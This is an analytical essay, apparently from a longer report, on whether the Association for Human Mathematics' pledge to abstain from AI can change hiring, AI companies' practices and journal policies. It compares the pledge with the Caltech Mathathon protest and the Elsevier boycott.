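A researcher could use the AHM's public list to track which jobs its members get. The 654 members who were in the caucus in October could be compared with the 354 who had kept the option of using AI. Both groups dislike the AI companies enough to refuse to work with them, so caucus members are more like these other members than like the profession at large.

A single hiring season would probably provide too little data. If one member in ten were looking for a post, there would be about 65 candidates in the caucus and 35 outside it. Even if 20% of the caucus candidates and 30% of the others found jobs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The researcher would need data from several seasons or a much bigger association.

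The groups may also differ in ways that affect hiring. Students with strong records might join the caucus because they can take the risk, which would make abstaining look harmless. Some members outside the caucus may not use AI at all. A fair comparison would match people by field, career stage and the papers they had written before September 2026. Even then, a committee might be reacting to a candidate's name on a public list rather than to a shorter publication record.

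Researchers could separate these explanations more quickly with an experiment in which people who serve on hiring committees rank invented applications that differ only in the number of papers, the quality of a recorded explanation and a statement about AI. If an applicant with four papers and an excellent explanation regularly ranked above one with eight papers and a poor explanation, a student could join the caucus with less fear. If the statement about AI changed the ranking by itself, members would know that making the promise can help or hurt an application.

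## Whether a voluntary pledge can change what others do

The AHM's members can promise only their own conduct, but the association also wants AI companies, journals and departments to behave differently. A pledge could help in four ways:

- Members withhold labour, which hurts companies only if they need it and can't easily get it from somebody else.
- Members withhold publicity, which matters if companies need the praise of the particular people who refuse.
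- Members change what the profession considers normal, but then editors and departments have to adopt rules that also bind people who never joined.
- Members support colleagues who already want to abstain, who only need to be able to find each other.

### The association's share of the profession

Nobody keeps a register of active research mathematicians, so the AHM's share of them can only be estimated. Its October membership of 1,008 equals 3.4% of the American Mathematical Society's roughly 30,000 members, but this overstates its share of the world's mathematicians because the AHM recruits in every country. Assuming there are 100,000 active research mathematicians worldwide, including doctoral students, the association has about 1% of them and its AI-free caucus about 0.65%. The association's share would be about 2% if the real total were 50,000, and 0.5% if it were 200,000.

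A small group can still matter if its members are concentrated in one field. One percent of all mathematicians could include a quarter of the experts in a narrow field, and a company that wanted advice in that field would notice their refusal. The AHM's list is public, so anyone could look up the members' fields to see whether they are concentrated in this way.

### How far AI companies need outside mathematicians

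In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians together for a weekend to finish writing questions for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. Scientific American reported that they split into groups of six and competed to devise problems they could solve but an AI model could not. One of them, Ken Ono, gave OpenAI's o4-mini what he called "a good Ph.D.-level problem" in number theory, which it solved in about ten minutes.

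Such a task typically involves 30 people, so a boycott by 1% of the profession would achieve little. If an organiser invited 30 mathematicians at random, there would be a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none had taken the pledge. An organiser who was refused could invite somebody else.

Companies also have less need for new problems than they did in 2025. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, and mathematicians have published lists of open problems for generations. AHM members still publish their problems, so the pledge doesn't withhold them.

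Checking proofs takes more human work, though less than it used to. Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but it doesn't assess whether the written proof is clear or credits the right people. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought 30 expert reviewers to Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to judge correctness, clarity and attribution. They graded anonymised answers to ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, but only four of its ten answers had adequate citations. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores, and the project called the exposition generally weak.

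Those reviewers did work that would be useful to any AI company. An AHM member could probably review for First Proof without breaking the first commitment, because First Proof is not a company, although Anthropic supplied one of the systems. The project published the problems, the solutions and the referee reports, so OpenAI can learn what its model does badly without persuading any mathematicians to work with it.

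The companies depend most on outsiders when they want a particular expert to explain a result. If Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had refused to lead the work on the exponential time hypothesis, OpenAI could not have found anyone else with their standing. But OpenAI could also have published everything and let people study it on equal terms, as the Advisory Group (AGMAI) wanted. In a statement quoted on 27 October by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the group expressed "great respect" for the scientists OpenAI had asked to lead such work, but called for immediate release because OpenAI had finished the Lean formalisation it had given as its reason for waiting.

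AI companies can also hire the mathematicians they need, as OpenAI did with Jacob Tsimerman and Anthropic with Levent Alpöge. Mathematical societies continue to present work in AI as an ordinary career. Less than two weeks after the AHM's launch, the Association for Women in Mathematics' *Communicating Employment Opportunities* advertised a seminar for its student chapters on 25 September, "From Theory to Technology: Mathematicians in AI". One seminar is little evidence of how many students want such jobs, but a company needs only a few of them and can raise its pay if good candidates hesitate.

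### Withholding praise

Publicity is harder to replace than labour, because reporters want to hear from mathematicians who don't work for the company. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, The Washington Post quoted Noga Alon of Princeton, who called it a "spectacular solution", and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who wrote that AI was helping people to explore "the cathedral of mathematics" more fully. It also quoted OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who said the model had needed no human input. Readers can discount Bubeck's enthusiasm because OpenAI pays him. They would have the same reason to discount Alon's if the company paid for it, so his independent praise is both more useful to OpenAI and harder to buy.

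The pledge's effect on others depends more on who refuses to help than on how many do. If the few people whom reporters call about a famous problem all declined to help with a company's announcement, that would hurt the company more than if a thousand doctoral students declined. But those few could still praise the proof to reporters without breaking the pledge.

Some results also need no endorsement. Everyone in mathematics knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean, and volunteers had confirmed the Lean code a day after Alpöge announced it. The AHM's communications group wrote the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the announcement to try to change how people saw the news. The statement argued that the hypothesis is valuable because it has guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the new proof "fails to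 advance mathematical understanding in the same way". It also objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof document or be responsible for it.

The group weakened its case by adding that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. Nobody can be fully certain about a long human proof either, and the checks on this one were far stricter than any referee's. The objection about responsibility is better, although Alpöge had put his name to the result.

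The statement also calls for "democratic oversight" of AI corporations, which in practice means asking governments to act, a more ambitious aim than anything members can achieve by refusing work. The pledge might help the association get a hearing, because people who have given something up are harder to dismiss than people who have only signed a letter, although 25 Fields medallists got a hearing without promising anything.

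### The Caltech Mathathon

The clearest recent case of mathematicians making an AI company back away is the dispute over the Caltech Mathathon, the students' contest to solve open problems with AI in 40 hours. On 1 September, the contest's website gave the dates as 9 to 11 October and listed ten supporters, including Anthropic, the coding company Cognition, the investment firm 8VC and, through its expMath programme, the US military's research agency DARPA. OpenAI joined later, and the organisers moved the start to 30 October.

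Tasmin Chu's name comes first under the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which was open to anyone at Caltech and to mathematicians elsewhere from doctoral level upwards. Peter Scholze was the 34th to sign. Roman Sauer, who would later praise some of OpenAI's October solutions, was the 13th. The signatories made five complaints:

- Undergraduates might not be able to check what the models produced, and other mathematicians would have to do it for them.
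- The event would give AI companies more financial and social influence over mathematics.
- Forty hours is too short to understand, solve and communicate a problem.
- The publicity would mislead people about what mathematicians do.
- Young participants might damage their reputations by appearing at an event so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The organisers' plans addressed part of the first complaint. Teams were to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the teams understood them, and the first prizes would go to good explanations as well as promising results. But the organisers intended to award a second round of prizes after "the math community has had time to verify these results", so they were counting on the unpaid checking that the signatories objected to.

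Other parts of the letter were less convincing. The signatories wrote that mathematics could not work if every researcher needed $20,000 in AI credits to prove a result. The sponsors had offered $2 million for a hundred teams, so $20,000 was the budget for a whole team. The signatories also called it "empirically dubious" that AI could solve conjectures faster than people, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had settled Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. Whether the warning about reputations came true depended partly on the signatories, since mathematicians like them would be the ones to think less of a participant.

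They asked the organisers to suspend the event and "give up this harmful enterprise entirely". Some of them had already suggested ways to restructure it and found the response inadequate.

Counts of the signatures vary. One count was 771, which fits the "hundreds of mathematicians" mentioned in Learning Curve's November podcast episode, *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*. Quanta Magazine gave the number as several thousand.

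OpenAI withdrew on 10 September, the same day Proofs and Prompts published the letter and a reply from the organisers. The organisers did not cancel, and OpenAI's exit alone gave the other sponsors no reason to leave. The dispute was still in the news on 30 September, when LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described the backlash. Anthropic had also left by the time the students agreed to look for better proofs of known theorems instead. By November the contest was called the Caltech x SAIR Mathathon, after Tao's nonprofit.

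The protesters did not get the cancellation they had asked for, but they got most of what they cared about. It helped that they were objecting to one event with a fixed date, and that the students who ran it needed the profession's goodwill, because leading mathematicians were unlikely to judge a contest they thought harmful. OpenAI also had little to lose by leaving. The company was in the middle of the quarrel over credit for Navier–Stokes, so the letter may not have been its only reason.

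The victory did not reduce the supply of AI-written mathematics. On 6 October, more than three weeks before the contest was due to start, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on its own.

The AHM cannot take credit for OpenAI's withdrawal, because the association introduced itself two days later. The letter committed its signatories to nothing, so even a mathematician who used Claude every day could sign it in good conscience. The Mathathon therefore shows the effect of a public complaint rather than a promise to abstain, although some of the signatories may have gone on to found or join the AHM. Anyone could check this by comparing the two lists of names.

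### The boycott of Elsevier

Mathematicians have tried a boycott based on individual promises before. In January 2012 Timothy Gowers, now a member of AGMAI, wrote on his blog that he would have nothing more to do with Elsevier, a large publisher of academic journals. A website called The Cost of Knowledge then let other researchers publicly promise not to publish in, referee for, or do editorial work for Elsevier's journals. They could choose any combination of the three. By 2016 more than 16,000 people had signed.

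The signers objected to high prices and limited public access to research. Many were also angry that Elsevier supported the Research Works Act, a US bill that would have stopped federal agencies from requiring free access to the research they paid for. On 27 February 2012, about five weeks after Gowers's post, Elsevier withdrew its support, and the bill's sponsors abandoned it the same day. The company also lowered the prices of its mathematics journals and opened some of their archives.

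These were real concessions, but they left Elsevier's business intact. When scientists at the University of California later announced their own boycott, Khoo's *Boycotting Elsevier Is Not Enough* predicted that the publisher would survive that one too, and called for an overhaul of scientific publishing. In 2025 Elsevier made an operating profit of just over £1 billion on revenue of £2.7 billion.

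The concessions also came too early for the withheld work to have caused them. A paper takes months to referee and publish, so Elsevier could hardly have been short of articles after five weeks. It was probably responding to the embarrassment and the prospect of a larger boycott. OpenAI's retreat from the Mathathon was similarly quick.

Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, examined whether the signers kept their word. Checking everyone would have taken too long, so they chose two fields, chemistry and psychology, each with about 500 signers who had promised not to publish with Elsevier. According to an excerpt reproduced by Digital Scholarship, they used sources such as Google Scholar, ResearchGate and personal websites to work out what these people had published since signing.

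In the four years after the boycott began, 38% had broken the promise. Heyman and colleagues estimated that only around 5,000 researchers were still clearly boycotting Elsevier by publishing elsewhere. That is far fewer than 62% of 16,000, presumably because many signatories had published nothing that would show whether they were keeping the promise. New signatures had also become rare.

If members of the AI-free caucus broke their promise at the same rate, about 405 of the 654 who belonged in October would still be keeping it in 2030. This is only an illustration, since chemists and psychologists may have felt less strongly about the boycott than the mathematicians who started it. Elsevier boycotters could also usually send a paper to another good journal and lose little, whereas caucus members give up AI help with nearly every project while their competitors keep it.

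Researchers would also be unable to repeat the study on the caucus. Every article in an Elsevier journal carries its authors' names, so two psychologists can find broken promises with a search engine, but a conversation with Claude leaves no public record. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a professor at Ghent University, tried to learn how common AI use is by opening every new paper posted to two sections of arXiv from 14 to 18 September and noting any statement about AI. De Bie also wrote to a set of authors about their duty to report their methods. Counting statements can identify people who disclose their AI use, but a caucus member who broke the pledge would be very unlikely to disclose it.

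Elsevier also depends more on academics than AI companies do. It sells articles that researchers write and referee for it, so it can't publish a paper they withhold. An AI company already has the published literature and loses nothing when one more mathematician declines to write a benchmark question. Academics had influence over Elsevier as customers too, through their libraries, but they have less over AI companies, which sell to everyone.

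Dutch universities used that influence in 2015. Unlocking Research's *Dutch boycott of Elsevier a game changer* (2015), a post on a Cambridge University blog, contrasted their campaign with earlier boycotts, which had "different levels of success". The universities were negotiating together over a contract that Elsevier wanted, and the Dutch government had set a target of making 40% of the country's scientific publications freely available by 2016. The universities asked Dutch editors-in-chief to resign from Elsevier's journals. If that failed, they planned to ask referees, and then authors, to stop working for the journals. The two sides reached an agreement that December.

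Universities could bargain in the same way over subscriptions to AI models, for example by demanding that a company protect unpublished drafts. The AHM has no contract to withhold, so it would have to persuade universities to do this.

Withdrawing labour can also be useful when it doesn't hurt the target much. In 2017 the four editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Algebraic Combinatorics* and their editorial board resigned in protest at the prices charged by its publisher, Springer. Springer found new editors, and the journal still appears eight times a year, but those who resigned started a free journal in the same field, which gave authors somewhere else to publish.

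### Changes in journals and departments

No journal, department, mathematical society or company is known to have changed a policy because of the AHM since October. The association is less than three months old and institutions change slowly, so this is weak evidence that the association never will influence one. Some institutions have changed in the direction it favours, but for their own reasons.

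Several Chinese journals have adopted rules stricter than the second commitment. 科学网's *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (2026) ("Several journals refuse AI-assisted manuscripts, even for polishing") reports that the editors of *Wutaishan Research* (五台山研究) announced on 15 October that they would reject any manuscript written, rewritten, polished or translated with AI, and might refuse the author's later submissions. Three journals at Shenyang Normal University, including its natural science journal, have stopped accepting such papers for the time being.

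The editors complained of empty prose, invented sources, altered quotations and authors who did not admit to using AI. They did not mention the AHM, and a campaign by Western mathematicians is unlikely to have influenced a journal about a Buddhist mountain. The editors' own workload was enough to make them act. This suggests that the AHM's best argument to a journal may be that a rule would save editors time, rather than that mathematics is a human endeavour.

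The Chinese rules share the AHM's problem with detection. The *Youth Journal* (青年学报) concedes that nobody can yet reliably identify AI-written text, so it cannot fully screen submissions or even the articles it has already published. It can at least reject a paper when its editors are confident that AI wrote it, and it invites authors to send "hand-made" work instead.

Small mathematics journals would be the most likely to act first. Harlev points out that small journals and conferences can decide quickly. They also depend on a few people, so three or four AHM members on an editorial board could get a rule adopted even though the association includes only about 1% of the profession. Members can referee and edit under the pledge, which gives them more influence over journals than over AI companies. The working group on journal policies could give these editors a rule to propose.

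Others are competing to set the norms. The Simons Foundation's programme uses money from OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops on standards for evaluating AI. Torres adds that the two companies are contributing tools and computing power, so they are helping to fund the standards that are supposed to govern their own products. The AHM's refusal to work with the companies protects it from that conflict of interest, but it may also keep its members from helping to write the standards.

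The AHM's statement of 7 October may have been part of the academic feedback that led OpenAI to change its release process later that month. But AGMAI had given the company detailed advice, and hundreds of mathematicians had publicly criticised the release, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the association made any difference.

### Support for people who already abstain

The Association for Human Mathematics can help mathematicians who want to avoid AI even if companies and journals ignore it. On its membership page, the association promises to "stand by our colleagues who choose not to use AI tools". Its founding announcement on Proofs and Prompts invited people to join if they had "reservations or doubts" about the way things were going.

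Mathematicians who abstain from AI are now common enough to have a nickname. Jennifer Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, reports on an MIT discussion of the opportunities open to mathematicians, including those who remain "AI vegans". The name is teasing, but people already known to abstain have less to explain when a new collaborator suggests asking ChatGPT.

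A public list could also increase the number of abstainers. Imagine a department with ten doctoral students who would all prefer to work without AI but do not want to be alone in doing so. One will abstain whatever the others do, the next will abstain if at least one other student does, the next if at least two do, and so on up to nine. The first student abstains, then the second, and eventually all ten do. If the second student instead needs two others, only the first abstains, and a visitor would wrongly conclude that the other nine were happy to use AI.

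If the hesitant students also count people elsewhere, 654 names on a web page can start the process again. The students might not count them, because a student in Leeds may care much more about rivals for the same jobs than about a professor in Toulouse. Even if the pledge succeeded completely, it would only bring in students who already wanted to abstain.

The AHM's list shows how many people have promised to do without AI models but not how many of them had been using one. A member who had never used one gave up nothing by joining the caucus, though their public support may still be welcome. The association could measure its effect on its own members by asking on the membership form whether they had used an AI model for research in the previous month.
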